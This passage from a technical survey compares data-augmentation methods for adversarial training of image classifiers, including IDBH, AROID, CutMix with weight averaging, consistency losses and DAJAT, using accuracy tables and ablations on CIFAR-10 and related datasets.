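| Dataset and network | Policy | Clean | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-34-1 | Baseline | 78.37 | 45.11 | 43.84 |
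| | IDBH | 79.07 | 46.15 | 45.65 |
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | Baseline | 82.50 | 48.21 | 42.46 |
| | IDBH, strong | 83.96 | 50.74 | 49.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | Baseline | 85.90 | 53.42 | 48.22 |
| | IDBH, strong | 88.61 | 55.83 | 54.01 |
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | Baseline | 90.55 | 47.48 | 40.86 |
| | IDBH | 93.70 | 54.56 | 54.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreAct ResNet-18 | Baseline | 46.94 | 20.19 | 13.82 |
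| | IDBH | 50.91 | 21.29 | 19.22 |

IDBH raised clean and robust accuracy in every row. With a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its last checkpoint was 1.8 points more robust than the early-stopped baseline, compared with 0.5 points for AutoAugment. IDBH also improved the narrow network, which AutoAugment made worse.

The 7-point gain on SVHN looks exceptional partly because the baseline had no augmentation. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain at the best checkpoint was only 1.1 points. Li and Spratling attribute this to reusing the CIFAR-10 settings without tuning them, but they did not test that explanation.

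In an ablation on the PreAct ResNet-18, replacing Cropshift with ordinary padding and cropping, and retuning the strength, lowered robust accuracy from 50.74% to 50.15% at the best checkpoint and from 49.99% to 49.25% at the last. Cropshift therefore accounts for about 0.6 of the 2.5 points that IDBH gained at the best checkpoint. Most of the rest must come from the other layers and the tuning, whose effects the ablation does not separate.

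### AROID: learning a policy for each image

IDBH uses the same settings for every image throughout training. *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2024) replaced the grid search with a second network that learns a policy for each image while the classifier trains.

This policy network takes an image and outputs probabilities for the options in four groups: flips, Cropshift, colour and shape changes, and erasing. The program draws one option from each group, applies the four in order, and then runs PGD and updates the classifier as usual. The groups allow about 38,000 combinations, including the option of no change in each group.

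After every five updates of the classifier, the program updates the policy network. It draws eight augmented versions of each image in a batch and gives each version $\hat x$ a score:

$$\big[L(\hat x+\delta)-L(\hat x)\big]-\lambda\,\big[L_{\text{ref}}(\hat x)-L_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

The first bracket, called vulnerability, is how much an attack raises the classifier's loss on the augmented image. The second, called affinity, is how much the augmentation alone raises the loss of a fixed reference model trained normally on unaugmented images. The update makes choices with above-average scores more likely. A larger $\lambda$ gives a milder policy.

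For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3. A slight rotation has a vulnerability of 1.0 and an affinity of 0.5, so it scores 0.85. A severe loss of contrast has a vulnerability of 1.1 but an affinity of 2.1, so it scores 0.47. The policy network learns to choose the rotation more often, because the low contrast makes the image much harder to recognise but adds little vulnerability.

A separate diversity term penalises probabilities that are far from their group's average. Without it, the policy network settled on a few options and could not recover, and average robust accuracy on a PreAct ResNet-18 fell from 50.6% to 22.5%. Removing vulnerability lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, and removing affinity lowered it by 1.2. However, the diversity term also keeps harmful operations in use if the list of options includes them.

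The figures below give the percentage robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. The SVHN row comes from the preprint by Li, Qiu and Spratling (2023). ViT means vision transformer, a different kind of network.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | AutoAugment | IDBH | AROID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 52.26 | 54.60 | 55.29 | 55.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B/4 | 46.72 | 47.47 | 49.63 | 51.25 |
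| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | 48.21 | 49.20 | 50.47 | 50.57 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 27.98 | 29.08 | 29.03 | 29.75 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct ResNet-18 | 24.83 | 25.28 | 26.24 | 26.56 |
| Imagenette, ViT-B/16 | 66.47 | 67.60 | 69.93 | 71.32 |
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | 47.56 | 54.15 | 54.56 | 54.49 |

AROID beat AutoAugment in every row, though by only 0.3 points on SVHN. Its advantage over IDBH almost disappeared with the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the two rows where Li and Spratling had tuned IDBH on the same network and dataset. In the other rows, IDBH used the settings from the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. AROID's main benefit may therefore be that it makes tuning on the network being trained practical, rather than that it treats each image differently. The learned policies did differ clearly between images in erasing, but only slightly in flips and crops.

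The Imagenette result says little about scarce data. That network had already trained on ImageNet, from which Imagenette's images come.

Learning the policy improved both robust and clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues sampled uniformly from AROID's options instead, the PreAct ResNet-18 reached 49.2% robust accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the baseline and 50.6% for AROID. Its clean accuracy was 81.0%, below both the baseline's 82.5% and AROID's 84.7%. In adversarial training, variety without control of hardness thus gave less than half of AROID's gain in robust accuracy, though variety may matter more than the search in ordinary training, as *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) also concludes.

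### What a policy search costs

Trying all 80 versions of IDBH on the PreAct ResNet-18 took 413 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or about 5.2 hours per version. AROID took 9.5 hours on the same kind of processor, less than the time needed to try two versions of IDBH. AutoAugment took 5,000 hours on an older processor, for ordinary training only.

Li and colleagues estimate from the number of passes through the networks that AROID adds at most 43.6% to the computation of adversarial training, but the measured times suggest a larger increase. Updating the policy a quarter as often and drawing four versions instead of eight reduced the time to 6.2 hours, with almost the same robust accuracy (50.5%). The user still has to tune $\lambda$, and each value needs another run.

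A learned policy can also be reused with a different dataset or model. Li and colleagues saved the policy network at every epoch and replayed the sequence while training a new classifier. On CIFAR-100, a policy learned on CIFAR-10 gave 29.7% robust accuracy, nearly the same as one learned on CIFAR-100 itself (29.8%). On the vision transformer, a policy learned with a PreAct ResNet-18 gave 50.7%, compared with 51.3% for one learned with the transformer and 49.6% for IDBH. Someone with a small dataset could therefore learn the policy on a larger, similar one, although CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are unusually alike.

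More recent work on learned policies mostly concerns ordinary training. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) adjusts the policy to the complexity of each image without a search, and *Ctrl-A* (2026) adapts augmentation during training. *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026) borrows from AROID and adds a penalty on excessive distortion, which serves much the same purpose as affinity.

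The choice of operations needs as much care as their strength, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*. On these images, which record hundreds of narrow colour bands, MixUp, Cutout, CutMix and AugMix gave unsatisfactory results. RandAugment improved both clean and robust accuracy after they removed Posterize, Solarize and Equalize, which do not suit such data. They recommend it especially for small training sets.

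### Hard examples

Some training images are difficult before any augmentation. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%.

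Lee and colleagues argue that the network can only memorise the hard images. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest was up to 100% when they were in the training set and 0% when they were left out. The 0% is less striking than it seems, because these are by definition the images that networks tend to get wrong.

Kaufmann and colleagues found that removing high-loss images was slightly worse than removing images at random. Lee and colleagues found a benefit, but it peaked when about 20% of the images were removed and then declined, so the two results may differ because of the amount removed.

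Their remedy keeps the hard images but softens the labels in proportion to difficulty. On STL-10, which has only 500 labelled training images per class, it raised robust accuracy from 33.1% to 34.8% with plain adversarial training and from 33.2% to 36.1% with TRADES. Removing the hardest tenth of the images instead gave no gain with plain adversarial training and a gain of 1.8 points with TRADES. On a small dataset, softening labels is therefore a better first choice than discarding images.

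Augmentation can also help to identify vulnerable images, on which a small change of input causes a large change in the network's output. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) used IDBH to find these images and attacked only the 20% to 30% of each batch with the largest output changes. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 18.7%, compared with 14.2% when they attacked every image, and training took less than half as long. But they tested only with PGD-50, and their baseline was weak. It reached 36.1% on CIFAR-10, whereas Li and Spratling's reference model, trained without any augmentation, reached 46.9% under a 50-step attack. The method may save time, but the gain in robustness needs to be tested against a stronger baseline.

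### Tuning with few images

On a small dataset, a policy search takes less time but gives noisier results. With 5,000 training images instead of 50,000 and the same number of epochs, trying 80 policies would take about 41 hours instead of 413. However, it is hard to tell which policy is best without holding out too many of the training images for validation.

Suppose 500 images are available for validation, and any two policies lead to different outcomes on 10% of them. Each policy's score then has about 1 point of independent random error. Even if all 80 policies were equally good, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2.4 points better than average, which is as large as IDBH's gain on the PreAct ResNet-18. With five policies, it would appear about 1.2 points better. A larger search can therefore find a policy that scores higher on the validation images but is no better than the others.

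Li and Spratling do not mention holding out images for their own search, and they used the test set to pick checkpoints. The same calculation for 10,000 test images gives a false advantage of about 0.5 points, so selecting on the test set could have inflated their 2.5-point gain but could not account for all of it.

AROID needs no validation images to learn its policy, because it computes the score on training images. This only partly solves the problem, since the user still has to choose $\lambda$ and a checkpoint. The reference model may also become less useful when images are scarce. If it has memorised a few hundred images, its loss may rise sharply after even a harmless change, which would push the policy towards very mild augmentation.

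With few images, a short search along one dimension is safer than a large grid. The search can reasonably start with the weak version of IDBH, without erasing and with Cropshift up to strength 5, which suited the narrow network. The next steps are to raise the Cropshift limit, then add erasing, and stop when robust accuracy on the held-out images clearly falls. Li and Spratling also suggest skipping any policy harder than one that has proved too hard. Retraining with the chosen policy and with the baseline, using new random seeds, and testing both once on untouched images gives a fair estimate of the gain.

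## Changing the training procedure to suit strong augmentation

Researchers can make augmentation work in adversarial training by choosing a milder or more varied policy, or by keeping the policy and changing the training procedure. Three groups took the second approach. Rebuffi and colleagues evaluated the network using a running average of its weights instead of the latest weights. Tack and colleagues penalised the network when its predictions for two attacked versions of one image disagreed. Addepalli and colleagues trained on mildly and strongly augmented copies together, with separate normalisation layers for the two. With a Wide-ResNet-34-10 on the full CIFAR-10, the three methods raised robust accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points over the same groups' baselines, which were either early-stopped or did not overfit.

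### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network. After each update of the weights $\theta$, the program moves the copy $\bar\theta$ slightly towards them:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Training goes on as before, and only the final tests use $\bar\theta$. Rebuffi and colleagues set the decay rate $\tau$ to 0.999, so the average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\tau) = 1{,}000$ updates. With their batch size of 512, that is about ten epochs of CIFAR-10. The method needs memory for a second copy of the weights and one quick addition per update.

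Weight averaging does not prevent robust overfitting. As training continues, the good early weights count for less in the average and the overfitted later ones count for more. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore proposed that averaging helps more when robust accuracy stays level from one snapshot of the weights to the next. Robust accuracy falls soon after the learning rate drops with base augmentation, but stays flat with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another.

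They tested this with a Wide-ResNet-28-10, trained with TRADES for 400 epochs with early stopping. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The CutMix figure for the latest weights is calculated from their comparison of one such model with a pair of them.

| Augmentation | Latest weights | Averaged weights | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 49.7 | 7.5 |
| Base augmentation | 53.7 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
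| CutMix | 52.5 | 57.5 | 5.0 |

Without averaging, CutMix was about 1 point worse than base augmentation, but with averaging it was 3 points better. Neither change did much alone, so most of the gain comes from combining them. This explains how earlier studies could test similar augmentations and find no benefit.

The row without augmentation does not fit the hypothesis, because averaging helped most there even though overfitting is worst. This is probably because the best snapshot comes very early. When Tack and colleagues trained without augmentation, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of the run. The learning rate is still high at that stage, so individual snapshots are noisy and averaging removes some of the noise.

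The decay rate supports the hypothesis more clearly. With base augmentation, the best value of $\tau$ was 0.9925, which averages over little more than one epoch. A longer average included too many overfitted snapshots. With CutMix, robust accuracy kept rising as the average became longer.

The right value of $\tau$ also depends on dataset size. With 5,000 images and the same batch size, 1,000 updates take about 100 epochs instead of ten. $\tau$ would need to be about 0.99 for the average to cover ten epochs.

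### Why averaged snapshots do better than single ones

Averaging several equally good models helps only if they make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues attacked three snapshots from one CutMix run. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but out of 10,000 test images, each misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly.

That count does not show how much averaging should help, because two wrong snapshots can also outvote a correct one. Pairs of separately trained models give a more direct estimate. Averaging the predictions of two CutMix models gave 56.4% robust accuracy, 3.8 points higher than one model. Two models trained with base augmentation reached 55.7%, 2.0 points higher than one model without weight averaging. CutMix therefore seems to produce models whose errors overlap less.

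Averaging weights gives exactly the same result as averaging predictions only when the predictions depend linearly on the weights. For example, if a model outputs $\theta^2 x$, averaging the weights 1 and 3 gives an output of $4x$, but averaging the two outputs gives $5x$. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks are close to linear locally. That property usually refers to changes in the input, however, and a model can be linear in its input without being linear in its weights, as this example is. The comparison with an ensemble is therefore only approximate, though the weight-averaged CutMix model did even better than the pair.

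### CutMix on different networks

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated the comparison on six networks, with weight averaging for both augmentations. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Network | Clean, base | Clean, CutMix | Robust, base | Robust, CutMix | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.12 | 80.57 | 50.52 | 52.28 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-34 | 84.68 | 83.35 | 52.52 | 54.80 | 2.28 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.32 | 86.09 | 54.44 | 57.50 | 3.06 |
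| Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 84.89 | 86.18 | 55.13 | 58.09 | 2.96 |
| Wide-ResNet-34-20 | 85.80 | 87.80 | 55.69 | 59.25 | 3.56 |
| Wide-ResNet-70-16 | 86.02 | 87.25 | 57.17 | 60.07 | 2.90 |

CutMix made every network more robust, but the two smallest lost clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy, which may be a poor exchange if attacks are rare. These losses are consistent with the earlier evidence that small networks fit heavily altered images less well than large ones do. Above a certain size, extra capacity made little difference to the gain from CutMix. The Wide-ResNet-70-16 has more than seven times as many weights as the Wide-ResNet-28-10 but gained no more.

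How well CutMix works also depends on the activation function and on which layers get weight decay. Addepalli and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with CutMix and the smooth activation function Swish, and measured 49.2% robust accuracy. Replacing Swish with the more common ReLU lowered this to 46.6%. Applying weight decay to the normalisation layers as well lowered it to 36.4%. Someone who adds CutMix to an existing program and sees robust accuracy fall should check these two settings before rejecting it.

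Averaging is not always necessary, since Li and Spratling gained 1.5 points from a tuned CutMix without it. The gain also depends on the images. On SVHN, CutMix with averaging added only 0.5 points, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to many images containing several digits.

Other policies gained less than CutMix in the same procedure. AutoAugment reached 55.7% on the Wide-ResNet-28-10, about the same as MixUp. CutMix combined with the shortened RandAugment policy reached 58.1%, 0.6 points above CutMix alone, but the combination benefited from tuning over 12 settings.

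### Consistency between attacked views

Tack and colleagues kept AutoAugment and changed the loss. For each image $x$, their program draws two augmented versions, or views, $T_1(x)$ and $T_2(x)$. It runs PGD-10 on each one separately to find the perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. The loss is then

$$\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2} L\big(f_\theta(T_i(x)+\delta_i),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\big(\hat f_\theta(T_1(x)+\delta_1)\,\big\|\,\hat f_\theta(T_2(x)+\delta_2)\big)$$

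The sum is the ordinary adversarial loss, averaged over the two views. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence of each view's predicted probabilities from the average of the two. It is zero when the predictions agree. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in most experiments.

The hat on $\hat f_\theta$ indicates that the predictions are sharpened by doubling the logits before computing probabilities. This turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Tack and colleagues sharpened the predictions because adversarially trained networks tend to be unconfident. Sharpening raised robust accuracy under PGD-100 from 55.8% to 56.4%.

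The extra term uses information that the label does not contain. For 77% of the attacked images that the network misclassified, the new prediction was the class that had ranked second on the unattacked image. If a car looks somewhat like a truck, an attack will probably make the network classify it as a truck, whether or not the picture is rotated. The loss trains the network to have the same likely mistakes on both views.

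Earlier methods for ordinary training match the predictions for clean views. Tack and colleagues also tried this, using AutoAugment in every run. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the last checkpoint.

| Extra term | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.41 | 55.18 |
| Match the two clean views | 88.01 | 53.11 |
| Match the two attacked views | 86.45 | 56.38 |

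Matching clean views raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.1. Attacking only one of the two views did no better, at 53.2%. A network can match clean views by becoming less sensitive to rotation and colour, without becoming less sensitive to attack.

The type of divergence also matters. When Tack and colleagues used TRADES and replaced Jensen–Shannon with Kullback–Leibler divergence, the network's average confidence on clean images fell to 0.37, compared with more than 0.56 for the other versions. This variant looked robust under PGD but not under AutoAttack.

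### How much the consistency term adds

Most of the improvement that Tack and colleagues report comes from AutoAugment, which accounts for 10.3 of the 11.5 points gained at the last checkpoint under PGD-100. The consistency term accounts for the other 1.2.

Early stopping reduces the combined gain. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The baselines use base augmentation, and the other models use AutoAugment with the consistency term.

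| Network and training | Baseline, best | Baseline, last | Consistency, best | Consistency, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18, plain | 47.63 | 40.43 | 49.05 | 48.57 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.32 | 46.32 | 49.01 | 47.68 |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10, plain | 51.24 | 45.62 | 54.08 | 52.36 |
| Wide-ResNet-34-10, TRADES | 53.02 | 46.17 | 53.11 | 51.94 |

With plain adversarial training, the best checkpoint improved by 1.4 points on the small network and 2.8 on the wide one. With TRADES, it hardly changed, so there the method only replaced early stopping. The gains with plain training may come mainly from AutoAugment, which alone gave Li, Qiu and Spratling 2.3 points on the same wide network.

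*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the consistency term because it reran the consistency method with base augmentation only. At the best checkpoint, the method raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.7% on a ResNet-18. On a Wide-ResNet-28-10, it reached 50.8%, compared with 51.0% for plain adversarial training. The consistency term alone therefore adds perhaps one percentage point on a small network and nothing measurable on a wide one.

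Attacking two views doubles the computation per epoch, but the method works nearly as well with half as many epochs. When Tack and colleagues cut training from 200 epochs to 100, the total computation was about equal to the baseline's, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.5%, compared with 48.6% for the full run.

A simpler change is to delay the strong policy. When Tack and colleagues used AutoAugment with TRADES and no consistency term, robust accuracy at the end of training was 46.0%, slightly below the 46.3% for base augmentation. Using base augmentation for the first 100 epochs and AutoAugment for the last 100 raised it to 48.5%. This takes no extra computation, but TRADES with early stopping still does better, at 49.3%.

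Wang and colleagues extended the consistency idea to blends of two views. Their program mixes the attacked views $x_1'$ and $x_2'$ pixel by pixel, and the extra loss term penalises the difference between

$$f_\theta\big(\beta x_1' + (1-\beta)x_2'\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \beta f_\theta(x_1) + (1-\beta) f_\theta(x_2)$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the views before the attack and $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Both views come from the same image, so the blend looks like a double exposure of one object and needs no blended label. Their method also uses a weaker attack on images that a perturbation of a tenth of the usual size can already push into the wrong class.

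It reached 51.8% under AutoAttack on the Wide-ResNet-28-10, 0.9 points above the original consistency method. On the ResNet-18, the difference was only 0.2 points, within the variation between runs. A version with weight averaging reached 51.7% on a PreAct ResNet-18, compared with 49.9% for plain adversarial training with weight averaging. The experiments used base augmentation, so the benefit of adding a strong policy is unknown.

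### Separate batch normalisation in DAJAT

Addepalli and colleagues argued that AutoAugment failed partly because altered training images differ from ordinary test images. Their method, Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT), trains on both kinds of image but processes them slightly differently.

The difference is in the batch normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network on a common scale. For a value $g$ in one channel of a layer, batch normalisation computes

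$$\hat g = a\,\frac{g-\mu}{s} + b$$

During training, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that channel over the current batch. During testing, the network uses running averages of both, collected during training. The scale $a$ and shift $b$ are learned weights.

A strong policy can interfere with these statistics. Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 on ordinary images and 3 on AutoAugment images. A layer that receives equal numbers of both will record a running mean of about 4, which is wrong for both. DAJAT therefore keeps two sets of $\mu$, $s$, $a$ and $b$, one for base augmentation and one for AutoAugment. The two kinds of image share all the other weights. The second set makes the network only 0.05% larger during training, and testing uses only the base set.

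With $T$ AutoAugment views per image, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\Big[\ell(x_{\text{base}})+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(x_{\text{auto},t})\Big] + w\,\mathrm{JS}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{base}}),\,f_\theta(x_{\text{auto},1}),\dots,f_\theta(x_{\text{auto},T})\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the TRADES loss for one view. The Jensen–Shannon term compares the predictions for the views before the attack, and its weight $w$ is between 1 and 3. Addepalli and colleagues recommend two AutoAugment views. One training step then works as follows:

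1. Set the current perturbation limit, which is 4/255 halfway through the run.
2. Make one view with base augmentation and two with AutoAugment followed by base augmentation.
3. Attack each view separately with two steps, each as large as the current limit. The base view uses the base normalisation set, and the other views use the AutoAugment set.
4. Find the AWP weight shift that most raises the loss on the base view. Leaving out the other views saves time.
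5. Compute the full loss with the shifted weights, update the weights, and remove the shift.
6. Update the running average of the weights.

Short attacks reduce the computation needed for training. Three views with two attack steps each need six steps per image, compared with ten in the usual TRADES procedure. However, a network can learn to defeat a short attack by making its gradients misleading, without becoming robust to longer attacks. This happened with a Wide-ResNet-34-10 when Addepalli and colleagues fixed the perturbation limit at 8/255 from the start. Clean accuracy was 91.5%, but robust accuracy was only 31.0%, compared with 57.0% when the limit rose during training. A ResNet-18 was almost unaffected, so a trial on a small network may not reveal the problem.

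One-step attacks carry an even greater risk of this sudden collapse, known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses weight averaging to recover from it. The program measures robustness during training and resets the network towards the averaged weights when needed. A constant pull of moderate strength towards the average destroyed training.

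### Which parts of DAJAT matter

Addepalli and colleagues removed or changed one part of their method at a time, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under the GAMA attack. Robust accuracy varied little between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 points.

| Views of each image | Change | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
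| Base | – | 82.41 | 50.00 |
| Base | Twice as many epochs | 83.05 | 50.31 |
| Two base | – | 83.93 | 49.88 |
| Two AutoAugment | – | 84.68 | 49.71 |
| Base and one AutoAugment | – | 85.60 | 51.27 |
| Base and one AutoAugment | No Jensen–Shannon term | 84.55 | 51.45 |
| Base and two AutoAugment | – | 85.99 | 51.71 |
| Base and three AutoAugment | – | 86.67 | 51.81 |
| Base and three AutoAugment | Single normalisation set | 86.68 | 43.57 |
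| Base and three AutoAugment | Single set, no Jensen–Shannon term | 75.64 | 4.20 |

Separate normalisation had by far the largest effect. With a single set, robust accuracy fell from 51.8% to 43.6%, and removing the Jensen–Shannon term as well reduced it to 4.2%. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that a single set makes it harder for training to converge.

That cannot be the full explanation, because clean accuracy did not change when they merged the two sets. They also saw high clean accuracy with poor robust accuracy when the two-step attack failed on the wide network. Merging the sets may have made the two-step attack fail here too. Repeating the test with a ten-step attack would help distinguish the two explanations.

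Two other results suggest that sharing the normalisation is not always so harmful. The same ResNet-18 still reached 50.0% when batches mixed base augmentation and AutoAugment without separate normalisation. Merging the sets lowered robust accuracy from 57.2% to 53.9% on the Wide-ResNet-34-10 with two AutoAugment views.

The two sets don't need to differ in every part. On the wide network, separating only the running averages gave 56.9%, and separating only the learned scale and shift gave 57.0%. The running averages were similar in most layers, while the scales and shifts differed clearly in the early layers. Which set is used at test time matters much more, as using the AutoAugment set lowered the network's robust accuracy on ordinary test images from 57.2% to 44.5%.

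The Jensen–Shannon term improved clean accuracy by about 1 point, and changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points when normalisation was separate. Tack and colleagues also found that matching clean views raised clean accuracy, but robust accuracy fell in their experiment. The TRADES loss may explain the difference. It already ties the prediction for each attacked view to the prediction for its clean version, so bringing the clean predictions together also tends to bring the attacked ones together.

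The two groups also disagree about base augmentation. When Tack and colleagues added a base view to their consistency term, robust accuracy under PGD-100 at the last checkpoint fell from 56.4% to 48.1%. They suspect that a consistency term should not include base views. DAJAT includes one in every step, and its separate normalisation may explain why this works.

### Does DAJAT need AutoAugment?

In the table above, an AutoAugment view gave a result 1.4 points higher than a second base view did (51.3% compared with 49.9%). But in another experiment on the same network, Addepalli and colleagues measured 51.3% with a second base view and 51.2% with an AutoAugment view. The two results for a second base view differ by far more than the variation between runs, so some setting must have differed, perhaps whether the second view had its own normalisation set.

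With two extra views, AutoAugment had 0.6 points higher robust accuracy than base augmentation (51.7% compared with 51.1%) and 2.4 points higher clean accuracy. In DAJAT, AutoAugment therefore improves clean accuracy more dependably than robustness.

The choice of policy matters much less than in ordinary adversarial training. With two extra views, robust accuracy was 51.6% for both Cutout and colour jitter, and 51.3% for RandAugment, which had reached only 44.7% alone. Strong changes to brightness or contrast also became harmless. MixUp and CutMix remained below 50.1%, but with the better settings for activation and weight decay, adding a base view with its own normalisation raised CutMix's robust accuracy from 49.2% to 52.0%.

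### Comparing cost and results

The table compares each method with its own baseline, using a Wide-ResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Accuracies are percentages. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack or an equally strong combination of attacks. The last column gives the number of attack steps per training image over the whole run.

| Method | Clean, baseline | Clean, method | Robust, baseline | Robust, method | Attack steps, baseline and method |
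|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix with weight averaging | 84.89 | 86.18 | 55.13 | 58.09 | 4,000 and 4,000 |
| AutoAugment with consistency, best checkpoint | 87.55 | 89.93 | 51.24 | 54.08 | 2,000 and 4,000 |
| DAJAT, 200 epochs | 85.36 | 88.71 | 56.17 | 57.81 | 2,000 and 2,100 |

The gains are not directly comparable because the baselines differ. Tack and colleagues started from plain adversarial training, which left more room for improvement. The DAJAT baseline already included TRADES, AWP and weight averaging. The CutMix baseline included weight averaging, so its gain of 3.0 points comes from adding the augmentation policy to a training procedure that already suits it.

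CutMix and DAJAT reached similar robust accuracy on this network, but DAJAT had higher clean accuracy. The difference in clean accuracy was larger on a ResNet-18, where DAJAT reached 85.7% and CutMix 80.6%, both with a robust accuracy of about 52.4%. Separate normalisation seems to prevent much of the loss in clean accuracy that strong augmentation would otherwise cause in a small network.

Addepalli and colleagues also directly compared methods after 110 epochs on the wide network. Under a 40-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 61.0% for DAJAT, 59.1% for TRADES with AWP, and 57.6% for CutMix. This comparison disadvantages CutMix, which had about a quarter of the training time that Rebuffi and colleagues gave it.

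DAJAT's advantage also depends on how long the baseline trains. With two AutoAugment views, an epoch on a ResNet-18 took 219 seconds, compared with 228 for TRADES with AWP. After 110 epochs, DAJAT reached 51.5% robust accuracy and the baseline with weight averaging reached 49.7%. When the baseline trained for 200 epochs, it also reached 51.5%, though its clean accuracy was 4 points lower than DAJAT's. On the wide network, DAJAT was still 0.8 points more robust after 110 epochs than the baseline was after 200.

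The gains from different changes are not additive. Weight averaging added 5 points with CutMix but only 0.2 to 0.3 in DAJAT. The learning rate is a likely reason. Rebuffi and colleagues kept it constant for the last third of training, so the snapshots continued to differ, while Addepalli and colleagues reduced it almost to zero, which left little variety to average. In DAJAT, AWP had also already removed most of the overfitting. *The Power of Many* (2025) argues that augmentations should be combined because single ones generally give little adversarial robustness, and proposes a method designed to be used with others. Any such combination needs its own ablation, because a part that helps in one procedure may be redundant in another.

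Weight averaging is the easiest change to try. One training run produces both the latest and the averaged weights, so comparing them requires only one extra evaluation. DAJAT requires changes to the network, the attack and the loss, and its epochs take two to three times as long as those of the two-step method it builds on. It also relies on batch normalisation, which most vision transformers lack. The consistency term works with any network, but with TRADES and early stopping there is little reason to expect it to help on the full CIFAR-10.

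## How the gains change as the training set shrinks

Strong augmentation recovers some of the robust accuracy a classifier loses when its training set shrinks, but most of the loss remains. A PreAct ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment and a consistency term reached 56.4% robust accuracy with all of CIFAR-10's training images and 41.2% with a tenth of them. It is less clear whether augmentation helps more when images are scarce. AutoAugment's gain in robust accuracy was about twice as large on training sets with many rare classes as on the full CIFAR-10, but on small balanced subsets, only the gain in clean accuracy clearly grew.

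### A tenth of CIFAR-10

Tack and colleagues trained on 10%, 20% and 50% of CIFAR-10. They compared AWP with their own method, which combines AutoAugment with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on two attacked views of an image. Their method did better, especially on the smaller subsets. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-100, in per cent.

| Training images | AWP | AutoAugment with consistency | Lead |
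|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 34.7 | 41.2 | 6.5 |

With nine tenths of the training images removed, AWP lost 20.7 points and the consistency method lost 15.2, about a quarter less.

The lead of 6.5 points probably overstates what augmentation contributes. Tack and colleagues report only PGD results for the subsets, and PGD overstates the robustness of their method more than that of AWP. On the full dataset, their method was 1 point ahead of AWP under PGD-100 but 1 point behind under AutoAttack. If the same 2-point shift applied to the smallest subset, the lead would be about 4.5 points.

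AWP may also have had too little training. With a batch size of 128, 200 epochs amount to about 78,000 weight updates on 50,000 images but 7,800 on 5,000, and Tack and colleagues do not mention a longer schedule for the subsets. AWP makes the training images harder to fit, and on the full CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy from 84.6% to 80.3%. A short run would therefore hurt AWP more than the consistency method, which also trains on two views of each image per update.

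Having few images per class cannot by itself explain the consistency method's lead over AWP. CIFAR-100 and a tenth of CIFAR-10 both have 500 images per class, but on CIFAR-100 the lead was only 0.6 points under PGD-100 and 0.2 under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many images in total as the CIFAR-10 subset, so both methods made ten times as many weight updates on it.

AutoAugment accounted for most of the gain that Tack and colleagues' method achieved over plain adversarial training on the full dataset. It may have done so on 5,000 images too, but they did not report results for AutoAugment alone on the subsets.

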